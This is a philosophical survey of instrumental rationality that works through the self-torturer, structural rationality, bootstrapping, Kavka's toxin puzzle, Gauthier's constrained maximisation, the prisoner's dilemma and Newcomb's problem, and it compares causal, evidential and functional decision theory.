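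Tenenbaum argues that judging an act by its place in a plan fits ordinary life better than decision theory does. He describes spacing out on the subway to work, when at any moment he could have graded a paper, read a book, played a game or moved to a slightly better seat. If rationality means choosing the best option at every moment, he probably fell short many times. A decision theorist can reply that people with limited minds do better to use rules of thumb than to keep comparing their options. Tenenbaum answers that the trip was perfectly rational as it was, since he was going to work and took the right means to get there.

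The decision theorist's reply seems good enough for the subway example, where little was at stake and comparing options takes effort. A better test would be a series of choices that ends badly even though someone makes each one carefully.

### The self-torturer

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1000, and he can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings. He starts at 0. Each week he may try out the settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays there or moves up one setting and receives $10,000, and he can never move down.

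Moving from setting 37 to 38 would bring him $10,000 and feel no different, and the same is true of every other step. So every week he seems to have a good reason to advance. But he can feel the difference between settings that are far apart. At 1000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

If *a* ≻ *b* means that he prefers *a* to *b*, then his preferences are:

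1 ≻ 0, 2 ≻ 1, …, 1000 ≻ 999, but 0 ≻ 1000

No assignment of utilities can match the self-torturer's preferences. The thousand preferences for moving up require u(1000) > u(0), and his preference for 0 over 1000 requires the opposite. Expected utility theory therefore implies that something is wrong with his preferences, but it doesn't identify a week in which he made a mistake. Each week he compared two settings and chose the one he preferred. Quinn's solution is that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he will want to go one setting higher when he gets there.

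Someone who prefers to assess each step separately might reply that an increase can be bad for him even if he can't feel it. Suppose that going from 0 to 1000 is as bad for him as losing $20 million. The average step is then as bad for him as losing $20,000 but pays only $10,000, so some steps must leave him worse off, whether or not he can tell which.

Money complicates the calculation because it is worth less to people the more they have. The first $10,000 might transform a poor man's life, while the nine-hundredth $10,000 would barely matter, so a few steps could be worth taking even if a long run of them is not. *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) describes a case without money, in which each notch permanently adds slightly to the man's chronic pain and gives him a brief burst of euphoria. If every burst is as good as the last, shrinking rewards can't explain the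 result. We have to decide whether pain that he can't detect counts against a step. It is strange to say that it does, since pain is bad because of how it feels. But if it doesn't, he can end up in agony after a thousand steps, none of which harmed him.

Another reply is that he should look ahead. The expected effects of moving from 0 to 1 include whatever he will do in later weeks, and if he expects to go all the way to 1000, he shouldn't start. He can work out a stopping point by reasoning backwards from the top of the dial. Suppose, for simplicity, that he would accept any total increase of up to 299 settings, with the money that goes with it, and refuse any increase of 300 or more. He would advance from every setting from 999 down to 701, knowing that he would end up at 1000. At 700, advancing would mean ending up 300 settings higher, so he would stay. By the same reasoning, he would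 stay at 400, and also at 100. Starting from 0, he should therefore go up to 100 and stop.

This keeps him out of agony, but the answer should not depend on whether the dial has a setting he would never use. If the dial went up to 1199, the same reasoning would lead him to stop at 299 with nearly $3 million. If it went up to 1200, he would stay at 0 and get nothing.

Tenenbaum objects to any theory on which there is an exact last setting where it is rational to stop. Suppose that setting is 400, and a woman's bad back already hurts exactly as much as setting 400 does. Researchers make her a one-time offer of $100,000, the amount per step in Tenenbaum's version, to test a cosmetic that will raise her pain to the level of 401. She can't feel the difference, and she has been looking forward to renovating her kitchen. It would be very odd to call her irrational for accepting, even though she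 faces the same trade between pain and money as the man on the dial. According to Tenenbaum, the difference is that the man's series of choices threatens his end of living a relatively pain-free life, while her single choice does not threaten hers.

On Tenenbaum's view, the man is permitted to turn down an option he prefers for the sake of an indeterminate end, and he must do so at some point, but there is no particular point at which he must. The baker who enjoys the radio is in the same position. Listening for one more millisecond never spoils the cake, but if he always listens for one more, he will never bake it. A person can therefore be rational at each moment of a period and still be irrational over the period as a whole. If so, we can't find the fault by assessing each step separately.

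Someone who thinks that undetectable pain is bad could avoid this conclusion by saying that the woman with the bad back is also making a mistake. That position is consistent, but it implies that she is worse off by more than $100,000 in a way she will never notice, which is harder to believe than Tenenbaum's account.

Tenenbaum's theory has more trouble with plans that nobody has started to carry out. He thinks it can do without Bratman's intentions for the future, because the rules for actions under way already cover them. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero imagines deciding to swim in a race tomorrow. He knows that he must register online and that registration is about to close, but he doesn't intend to register. He is already irrational, although he has done nothing yet about the race. Tenenbaum could say that the action began with the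 decision and that Brunero is in a gap before its first active part. Brunero replies that if he never does anything towards the race, there is no action for the gap to belong to, just as there is no hole once someone has eaten the doughnut. Brunero seems to be right, which is a reason to keep Bratman's intentions as well as Tenenbaum's extended actions.

### Structural rationality

A smoker may be in much the same position as the self-torturer. Nida-Rümelin (1997), in *Structural Rationality and Coherentism*, describes a man who by his own reckoning would be better off the sooner he quit, even counting the pleasure of smoking. If he keeps smoking, most people would blame weakness of will, meaning that he knows what would be best but can't get himself to do it. Nida-Rümelin suggests that he may instead be choosing each act correctly by its consequences, because he never faces the decision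 to quit. He only decides whether to have this cigarette, which he will enjoy and which will make almost no difference to his health.

Nida-Rümelin's alternative is *structural rationality*: a single choice is rational if it fits a larger structure of action that the agent endorses, such as a policy, a social role or a whole way of life. In *Weakness of Will* (2019), he uses this idea to redefine the smoker's problem. He defines weakness of will as picking the best act at a given moment when doing so is structurally irrational, and strength of will as doing, at that moment, what one has recognized as structurally rational. So the smoker who lights up because he judges this cigarette worth it is weak-willed even if he is right.

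*Die Vielfalt guter Gründe und die Theorie praktischer Rationalität* (1994) argues that people have many kinds of good reasons. In one example, a dinner guest passes the salt because his neighbour has asked for it. Her request is normally a complete reason. The guest doesn't need to show that passing the salt has the best consequences, and he has this reason even if he thinks people are healthier with less salt. Justifying the act by weighing its consequences would be impolite, because he would not be accepting her request as a reason in its own right.

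Another example is an official who is offered a bribe to speed up an application. The official would gain, the applicant would gain more than the bribe costs, and nobody else would be affected at first. The official can refuse because his job doesn't allow it, without believing that taking the money would make the world worse. Even calculating the benefits could count as a breach of duty. Bribes usually damage public trust, as a defender of expected effects would point out, but an honest official refuses without first finding out whether this one would. Nida-Rümelin accepts in his later work that some acts maximize utility or self-interest, but he denies that an act based on a social role is irrational just because we can find no maximizing rule behind it.

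According to *Structural rationality in game theory* (Nida-Rümelin, 1998), people arrive at the opposite view by questioning established rules. When they find no satisfactory justification for a rule, some become sceptics and others look for rational grounds. It then seems natural to say that a rational person chooses acts as means to the effects she prefers, rather than following convention or habit. This easily leads to the view that she should always choose the act with the best effects.

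Nida-Rümelin uses cooperation to connect the different kinds of reasons. People can have a good reason to do their part in something they want the group to do, even when each would gain by staying out, as in the prisoner's dilemma. He applies the same idea to one person's acts at different times. The smoker's choices this week and next year have to fit together if he is to have the life he wants, and choices that are each optimal usually don't produce such a life.

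Structural rationality depends heavily on what the agent endorses. If a man endorses smoking whenever he feels like it, every cigarette he smokes fits his structure perfectly. Nida-Rümelin acknowledges that it is hard to say when reasons of cooperation should prevail over the reasons they are built on, and he doesn't think people should cooperate in every prisoner's dilemma. Without an account of which structures deserve endorsement, the theory can explain what is wrong with smoking when the smoker wants to quit, but not when he is content to continue.

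Nida-Rümelin rejects choosing by consequences but keeps decision theory. He interprets its axioms, the conditions on preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern used, as requirements of coherence. On his reading, "she maximizes expected utility" means only that her preferences fit together. They could come from her promises or her manners as well as from a concern for consequences.

The economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest challenges this combination. The guest would enjoy a bigger piece of cake, but he thinks it rude to take the largest one on the plate.

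| Pieces on the plate | What the guest takes |
|---|---|
| Small, medium, large | Medium |
| Small, medium | Small |

The guest takes the medium piece over the small one when there is a large piece, and the small one over the medium when there isn't. If each piece has a fixed utility, the medium piece must be worth both more and less to him than the small one. His choices also break the common consistency condition that the best option in a set is also the best in any subset that contains it. Yet he is not confused. Sen proposed giving up some principles of decision theory, while Nida-Rümelin keeps them and describes the options more fully. Taking a medium piece and leaving a larger one for someone else is a different option from taking a medium piece that is the largest on the plate. Under this description, his choices are consistent.

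### Keeping to the plan as an outcome

This solution to the guest's problem raises a difficulty for the argument from plans. If leaving the larger piece can be part of the outcome, so can having kept to one's plan. If having kept to the plan is given enough utility, the self-torturer maximizes expected utility by staying at his chosen stopping point, and the official does so by refusing the bribe. Judging acts by their place in a plan then looks like judging them by their effects, with having kept to the plan counted among those effects.

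Judging an act by its place in a plan differs from judging it by its effects partly because having kept to a plan isn't an effect in the ordinary sense. When a dinner guest passes the salt to a neighbour who asked for it, the effects are that she has it and her soup gets saltier. That he did what she asked is a description of his act, not a further effect of it. Expected utility can include this fact, since the utility u(a, s) can depend on the act a as well as the state of the world s. But anyone who includes it is no longer judging acts only by what they bring about.

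Redescription also makes it too easy to be consistent. Suppose another guest takes the medium piece from three and the small piece from two because he prefers whichever piece is nearest the window. If a piece's position can count as part of the outcome, he is consistent too. If any difference can count, no pattern of choice is inconsistent. To call any pattern inconsistent, we have to say which differences it makes sense to care about. We count leaving a larger piece behind as part of the outcome because we already think politeness gives the polite guest a reason to leave it.

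Tenenbaum doubts that anyone could finish describing the options. Mary prefers apples to pears, but not a rotten apple to a decent pear. If we say instead that she prefers fresh apples to pears, she might still choose a perfect pear over a dry fresh apple. He thinks someone inventive enough could find a counterexample like this to any description we settle on.

A decision theorist can fairly respond that utilities only record what people care about, and some people care about keeping to their plans. Mintoff reports that Bratman considers an agent who simply wants to "stick to her guns", though Bratman doesn't endorse this as an account of how intentions matter. Such a desire would help the self-torturer if his pride in sticking to his plan was worth more to him than $10,000 at every offer. A self-torturer without that pride would have no reason to stop, although he is heading for the same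 agony. Even a proud one would still need to decide where to plan to stop before his pride could keep him there.

Redescription works better for the polite guest than for the self-torturer. Nida-Rümelin and a defender of expected utility can agree about which piece the guest should take and the utilities that represent his choice. They disagree about whether he leaves the large piece to bring about a world in which he has left it, or because taking it would be rude. The second explanation is much closer to what a polite person would say.

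### Foolish plans

Suppose the woman on the jetty has a good boathook at her feet but decides to row round the headland for help. She unties the boat and fits the oars. Both are sensible steps in her plan, but the man drowns while she is taking them. If a step is rational because of its place in a plan, it seems anyone can make an absurd act rational by first adopting an absurd plan. Bratman himself raised this problem, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*.

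Cullity (2008) develops the objection in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* with the example of a patient whose doctor has convinced him that a drug will cure him, when in fact it will kill him. The patient has no reason to take it, only a false belief that he does. If decisions were reasons, deciding to take the drug would give him one. With a lethal drug this hardly matters, because the reason against taking it is so much stronger. But if we imagine the drug's effects becoming milder, from death to pain to slight irritation, the reason against taking it eventually becomes weaker than the reason his decision supplies. His decision, though based on a mistake, would then make it true that he should take the drug.

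*The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (Raz, 2005) gives the example of a would-be murderer. He can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. But if he never gets round to buying the poison, he is irrational in the same way as someone who neglects the means to a worthy end. So whatever plans contribute to rationality, wicked and silly plans seem to contribute it as well as good ones.

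There are also cases in which forming an intention does seem to make an act rational. Mintoff imagines offering someone thirty dollars now to mow his lawn for the next ten weeks while he is away. Before she agrees, mowing isn't worth the effort. After she has sincerely agreed and taken the money, nobody would call her irrational for going ahead. Mintoff considers four explanations:

- Her intention is really a desire or preference, and those already provide reasons.
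- Her intention is a reason of its own kind.
- Her intention removes the alternatives, as if she had handcuffed herself to the mower.
- Her intention works through some other desire, such as wanting to be steadfast.

He rejects the comparison with handcuffs because someone in handcuffs may be struggling to get free, whereas someone with an intention favours what she intends and can still change her mind. He also criticises the versions of the fourth explanation that he examines, and he has argued against the first elsewhere. He concludes that we should look more closely at the idea that intentions are reasons in themselves, which David Gauthier defends. The lawn is not an ideal test, though, because she made an agreement and took the owner's money, which are good reasons to mow whether or not intentions are reasons.

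Even on Gauthier's view, it isn't rational for the woman in the boat to stick to her plan. He holds that keeping a commitment is rational only if one expects to end up better off than if one had made no commitment. If she had made no plan, she could have picked up the boathook.

John Broome responds to bootstrapping by changing what rationality requires. In the version that Cullity discusses first, people ought to see to it that, *if* they intend an end and believe some means is necessary, *then* they intend the means. The requirement covers the whole conditional, so if the woman intends to row for help and believes that she must untie the boat, she can meet it by intending to untie the boat or by giving up the plan. She violates it only by keeping the plan and the belief without intending to untie the boat. So the plan gives her no reason to untie it, and we can still say what is wrong with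 someone who sits in a moored boat intending to row away.

Broome later restated this as a requirement of rationality instead of a claim about what people ought to do. Cullity considers the new version an improvement but too narrow, since it applies only when someone believes that she will not take the means unless she intends to *now*. A woman could intend for thirty years to become an opera singer and believe that she needs lessons, yet never violate Broome's requirement, because she never believes that today is the day to arrange them. Cullity therefore proposes requirements that cover a period of time. Roughly, if throughout a period someone intends an end and believes that she needs to settle on a means by a certain time, she must have settled on one when she believes that time has come. A companion requirement covers people who settle on a means but never try to carry it out.

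Raz also denies that plans create reasons, but he explains how someone can have reason to take a step in a plan. If someone has a good reason to do something, and nothing defeats that reason, he has reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible. This gives him reason to take a particular step only if he has adopted the plan and is still pursuing it, and the plan is still likely enough to work. For example, someone who has reason to visit his grandmother on Easter Island today has reason to buy a plane ticket, but not if an air strike has grounded the planes. On this account, the woman has a good reason to save the man but none to untie the boat, because rowing round the headland won't save him in time. Judging her act by its place in her plan therefore requires judging the plan too.

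A bad decision can still change what someone has reason to do. In one of Cullity's examples, he is standing in a supermarket queue when he notices that his toothpaste costs five cents more than a better brand. He chose badly, but it may no longer be worth going back. If the woman is most of the way round the headland when she remembers the boathook, rowing on may be the man's best chance. Her reason to continue is then her position on the water, which resulted from her foolish decision. A decision can also matter when the reasons for each option are equally good. Once Cullity decides to go on holiday to Tasmania rather than Melbourne, he no longer has enough reason to accept a free map of Melbourne. And when a group has decided something by a fair procedure, fairness can give its members a reason to carry out the decision even if it was mistaken.

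A good plan can also have foolish steps. Cullity mentions someone who takes a taxi to work every day and has it wait outside with the meter running until five. The arrangement works, and he may be rich enough that the expense doesn't frustrate any of his current ends, but it is still a terrible way to get home. An act's contribution to a plan may be the reason for doing it, but there can be reasons against it that have nothing to do with the plan.

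Anscombe's man at the pump is a more serious problem for the argument. She considers a version in which he knows the water will poison the people in the house, but says he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so, and it is reasonable to doubt him. But if he is telling the truth, his series of answers to "Why?" ends with filling the water supply, and every stroke of the pump serves that end well, even though he has an overwhelming reason to stop.

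## When the best plan includes an act with worse effects

Rowing round a headland while a man drowns within reach of a boathook is a bad plan, so its steps are naturally hard to defend. But an excellent plan can also include a step that does only harm by the time the agent reaches it. That step looks irrational if we judge it by its expected effects, but it may look rational if we judge it by its place in the plan.

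### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check at midnight whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind once you have it.

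This sounds like the easiest million anyone ever made. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument that you can't win it, which goes roughly like this:

1. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and nothing you do then can change that.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink it, because it would make you ill.
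4. You know all this tonight.
5. You can't intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So you can't intend tonight to drink the toxin, and you can't win the money.

If you plan to form the intention now and drop it after midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin. At most, as Kavka puts it, you intend to intend to. The billionaire's contract rules out outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, and it also rules out hypnotists.

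Kavka allows that a promise to yourself could work if you were one of the strange people who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. *Resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) is more hopeful about these methods, and suggests that a reflective person may be able to make what Ainslie called "private side bets". Roughly, you treat something you value, such as your confidence in your own resolutions, as depending on whether you keep this one. A person who can do that has a reason to drink, so step 2 is false of him, but the puzzle remains for everyone else.

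Kavka argues that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, so we can't intend whatever we like, just as we can't believe whatever we like. If the billionaire offered you a million dollars to believe that the moon is hollow, you would have an excellent reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. In the toxin case, the money gives you a reason to intend to drink but no reason to drink. People usually judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and here the two tests conflict.

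Not everyone accepts this diagnosis. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reports continuing disagreement about what prevents the intention. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best action, but he considers the action it identifies irrational and concludes that the model is useless to a rational player.

### Keeping to a plan that was worth adopting

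David Gauthier rejects step 2. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he uses a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested both crops together. The first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he needn't worry about his reputation, and he doesn't care about his neighbour either way. Once the neighbour has helped him, helping in return will only make him worse off. The neighbour foresees this and is a good judge of sincerity, so he doesn't help, and they both harvest alone.

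The farmer would gain by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return the help. He can't give that assurance sincerely while believing that, when the time comes, he will have most reason to break his word. He could give a sincere assurance and later change his mind and break it, but he can't plan to do both.

Gauthier thinks the farmer is wrong about his reasons. He assesses a way of deliberating by how well life goes for the person who uses it, counting the opportunities it opens as well as the acts it selects. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to honour his assurances can give them sincerely, and so gets his neighbour's help. For Gauthier, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating would select it, even if another act would have better effects from then on. So he concludes that the farmer should help with the second harvest and that you should drink the toxin.

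Gauthier thinks it is rational to keep a commitment only if keeping it doesn't leave you worse off than if you had made none. Suppose a man promises to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so it is rational for him to break the promise, whatever morality requires. But if he offers $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50, he should still pay, provided that it is worth $100 to him. Drinking the toxin passes the same test, because a million dollars and a day's illness is much better than neither.

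Most threats fail Gauthier's test. Suppose two neighbours share a lane, and one of them stops helping to maintain it. The other threatens to let the lane fall apart, though he would rather repair it alone than do without it. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's test he shouldn't carry it out. Because he knows this, he can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had earlier defended deterrence as rational, and he acknowledges that this result would make his defence mistaken.

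The result also raises a problem for Gauthier's argument about assurances. If the threat was very likely to work, making it sincerely was the plan with the best expected effects, just as giving a sincere assurance was. At the start of both cases, the person can benefit only by being willing to do something that would leave them worse off than not doing it. The farmer has to do it when things have gone well, and the threatener when they have gone badly. That may be a good reason to treat the cases differently, but doing so means that Gauthier doesn't simply recommend keeping to whatever plan was best to adopt.

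Levy also counts Edward McClennen among the philosophers who think it rational to drink. McClennen treats the puzzle as a coordination problem between you tonight and you tomorrow afternoon. He defends resolute choice, which here means deciding tonight to drink and then drinking tomorrow. Someone who knows he always decides afresh will foresee that he won't drink, so he can't adopt the plan and misses the million that a resolute person gets.

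Resolute choice already looked doubtful as a guide for the woman who had resolved not to drink at the bar, because her preferences had changed by the time she got there. The toxin case seems even harder for resolute choice. When the woman made her resolution, she wanted to keep it, but nobody wants you to drink the toxin. Even at midnight, you needed only to intend to drink it. Once the money has arrived, you could pour the toxin away without letting down your earlier self.

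### Rational irrationality

Parfit holds that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally. He adapts an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to kill his children unless he opens the safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational.

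On this view, if the billionaire let you take a pill that convinced you that drinking the toxin was rational, you should take it. You would then form the intention, win the million and drink, but your new belief would be false and drinking would be a mistake.

Gauthier argues with an "objector" who holds this view and who he says might be Parfit. He grants that the objector is consistent but thinks it odd that a rational person should have to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants. Suppose you could satisfy the billionaire by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. A million dollars would be worth the miserable night. Gauthier argues that making up your mind to drink must also be rational, since it would get you the same million without the night on the couch.

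The objector can agree that it would be rational to make up your mind to drink, if you could. But on the couch you never have to choose to drink, because the lock releases the toxin whatever you want by then. The example therefore doesn't show what to choose when your hands are free. Gauthier says he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Parfit could accept that, since it concerns what sort of person to be.

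Levy sides with the objector. He agrees that you would be better off intending to drink and then drinking than doing neither. It doesn't follow that drinking is better than not drinking. Gauthier judges the whole course of action by comparing its outcome with that of the alternative course. Levy argues that Gauthier should judge the drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and drinking has the worse outcome.

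Gauthier could reply that this begs the question. He holds that acts have no rational status apart from the deliberation that selects them, so parity has nothing to apply to. The reply is consistent, but if someone asked you at the moment of drinking what good it would do, you could only answer that people who think this way tend to become millionaires, even though you already have the money.

### The prisoner's dilemma

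The farmers take turns, so one of them acts knowing what the other has done. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two people choose at the same time, in separate rooms, and will never deal with each other again. Each can cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the possible results are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
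|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | You get nothing, the other gets $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000, the other gets nothing | $1,000 each |

Whether the other person cooperates or defects, you get $1,000 more by defecting. Defecting therefore has better effects for you, and decision theorists say that it *dominates* cooperating. The other person can reason in the same way, and if you both defect, you each leave with $1,000 when you could each have had $1 million.

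Gauthier's answer, developed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is to become a *constrained maximiser*. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as she expects to do better that way than if everyone defected. She defects against the rest. A *straightforward maximiser* makes the choice with the best effects for him, so here he always defects.

Which disposition pays better depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose your partner cooperates if he thinks you will, and he judges you correctly nine times in ten. If you are disposed to cooperate with him, you can expect

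0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

and if you are disposed to defect, you can expect

0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So being a constrained maximiser pays among people who are good judges of character, but costs you $1,000 among people who can only guess. Even with a perfect judge, cooperating costs you $1,000 once he has made up his mind. Parfit could therefore say about cooperating what he would say about drinking the toxin, that it is irrational even if the disposition to do it is worth having.

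Nida-Rümelin's theory of structural rationality doesn't require that the disposition to cooperate benefit you. Cooperating can be rational just because it is your part in the pattern that you and the other person both prefer. If you were sure that the other person would defect, there would presumably be no joint pattern to take part in.

A defender of expected utility could again count doing your part as something you value. If it is worth more than $1,000 to you, you aren't in a dilemma. But we could put you back in one by raising the reward for defecting until it outweighs that concern. Nida-Rümelin would deny that some reward must be large enough to outweigh your concern for the joint pattern.

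The Prisoner's Dilemma changes if the other player is very like you. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent playing against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does. She can't influence her twin's choice, but she can be confident that it will match her own. Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner.

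### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in a 1969 paper. In front of you are a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99 per cent of the time has already predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. The contents of the box will not change now.

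| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **You take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are your payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma, with the predictor in place of the other prisoner. Taking both boxes dominates taking one. But if we ask how people can expect to do given what they choose, one-boxers average

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

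and two-boxers average

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxers would still do better on average with a much less accurate predictor than this. If she is right with probability *q*, one-boxers average 1,000,000*q* and two-boxers average 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*q*, so one-boxers do better if she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

To apply the expected utility formula to Newcomb's problem, we have to say more exactly which probability it uses. *Evidential decision theory* uses the probability of a result given that you perform the act. Taking only the opaque box would be very good evidence that it is full, so on this theory you should take only that box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act can bring about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, it takes the dependence of an outcome's probability on your choice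 to be causal "rather than merely evidential". Your choice can't affect what is already in the box. If the chance that it is full is *p*, taking only the opaque box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so on this theory you should take both whatever *p* is.

Redrawing the table does not seem to settle the matter. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) compares the table above with one whose columns are "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then gets you $1,000,000 if she is correct and nothing if she is mistaken, while two-boxing gets you $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither choice dominates. A causal decision theorist will object to the new columns because whether the prediction was correct depends on what you do now, while the prediction itself doesn't. That objection seems fair, but a one-boxer who doubts that only causal dependence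 matters has no reason to be persuaded by it.

Evidential decision theory also seems to give the wrong answer in one case. Suppose smoking doesn't cause cancer, and the two are correlated only because a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. A woman who would enjoy smoking doesn't know whether she has the lesion. Smoking would be evidence that she has it, so evidential decision theory, in its simplest form, recommends that she give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Causal decision theory recommends that she smoke.

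Some evidential decision theorists reply that she can already feel how much she wants to smoke, so smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case where this reply doesn't help. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether it does and sends her a letter only if either the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

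Together, the cases show the difference between three easily confused questions: what the act causes, what being disposed to do it causes, and how people who choose it tend to fare.

| Choice | Effects of the act | Effects of being disposed to it | How those who choose it fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking the toxin | A day's illness | A million dollars | Unknown, since you are the first to get the offer |
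| Taking one box | $1,000 less | Very probably a full box | Much richer on average |
| Not smoking, in the lesion case | A lost pleasure | None on the lesion or the cancer | Less cancer on average |

Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects. Evidential decision theory relies on how people who choose the act tend to fare, at least where the agent has no better evidence about herself. Gauthier starts from the effects of being disposed to choose it. His concern differs from the evidential theorist's in a case where not smoking is correlated with good health but a disposition to avoid smoking does nothing to cause it.

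### Assessing a decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory on which the agent takes one box and also smokes. Their *functional decision theory* treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed procedure that turns beliefs and goals into a choice. The agent asks which output would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

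They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7336, the other will too. A good predictor has in effect run the agent's procedure in advance. So when the agent imagines her procedure producing "two boxes", she must also imagine the predictor foreseeing this and leaving the box empty. The lesion isn't running her procedure, so when she imagines smoking, her chance of cancer stays the same. The theory also recommends cooperating with a psychological twin.

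Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory in a case adapted from Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 once they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she can detect a lie 99 per cent of the time. Once he is safe in the city, paying won't cause anything good, and it can't be evidence that she will rescue him, because she already has. So causal and evidential decision theory both recommend not paying. But if he can foresee in the desert that he won't pay, he will probably die there. Counting death as a loss of $1,000,000, a man who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and one who would lie about it loses $990,000. Functional decision theory recommends paying, even if he made no commitment beforehand, as Gauthier's farmer must. It is enough that the driver's prediction depended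 on how he would choose.

The same reasoning leads Yudkowsky and Soares to recommend taking only one box even if both boxes are transparent and you can see the million. Many people find this absurd, though apparently not everyone does. The philosopher Schwarz found that few of the one-boxers in one of his classes reasoned as evidential decision theorists. Many reasoned instead about committing to one-boxing, and agreed that this reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent. Evidential decision theory recommends taking both in that case.

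The main objection to the theory is clearest in a case of blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information about a woman, costing her $1,000,000, unless she sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would hurt the blackmailer too, so the blackmailer runs the program only after predicting that she will pay. Suppose the chance of wrongly predicting that she will pay is 0.0009. If she is the sort of person who pays, she always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If she is the sort who refuses, she loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that she should refuse, even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake, when refusing will cost her $1,000,000 and paying would cost only $1,000.

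Her refusal then saves $1,000 and costs $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy by $100 on average, but the blackmailer has already made the prediction, so her refusal can no longer affect it. Someone who agrees with Parfit will say that she was rational to become a person who refuses but is now irrational to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she should choose the output that does best across all the situations her procedure might face, including those in which no letter comes. That explains why they favour refusing, but refusing still leaves her worse off once she has the letter.

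The agent also has to work out what would happen if its procedure produced "two boxes" when it actually produces "one box", even though it is logically impossible for it to produce both from the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, or of how to discover which things in the world depend on a procedure's output. The dependence is easy to see with identical calculators, but much less clear with a predictor who relies on your age and taste in music, and who could be right just as often without running anything like your procedure.

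### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a short question for two-boxers: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? As an argument against causal decision theory, it goes like this:

1. One-boxers come away from Newcomb's problem with more money on average than two-boxers.
2. Anyone who understands the problem can see this in advance.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. A theory of rational choice shouldn't recommend what foreseeably does worse.
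5. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing.
6. So causal decision theory is wrong.

Two-boxers can accept the first two premises and still object to the third. "One-boxing does better" might mean that people who take one box end up richer, which is true. It might also mean that you would end up richer by taking one box than by taking both, which two-boxers think is false whatever the predictor has done. Most one-boxers could have had $1,001,000 and took $1,000,000, while most two-boxers could have had at most $1,000 and took it.

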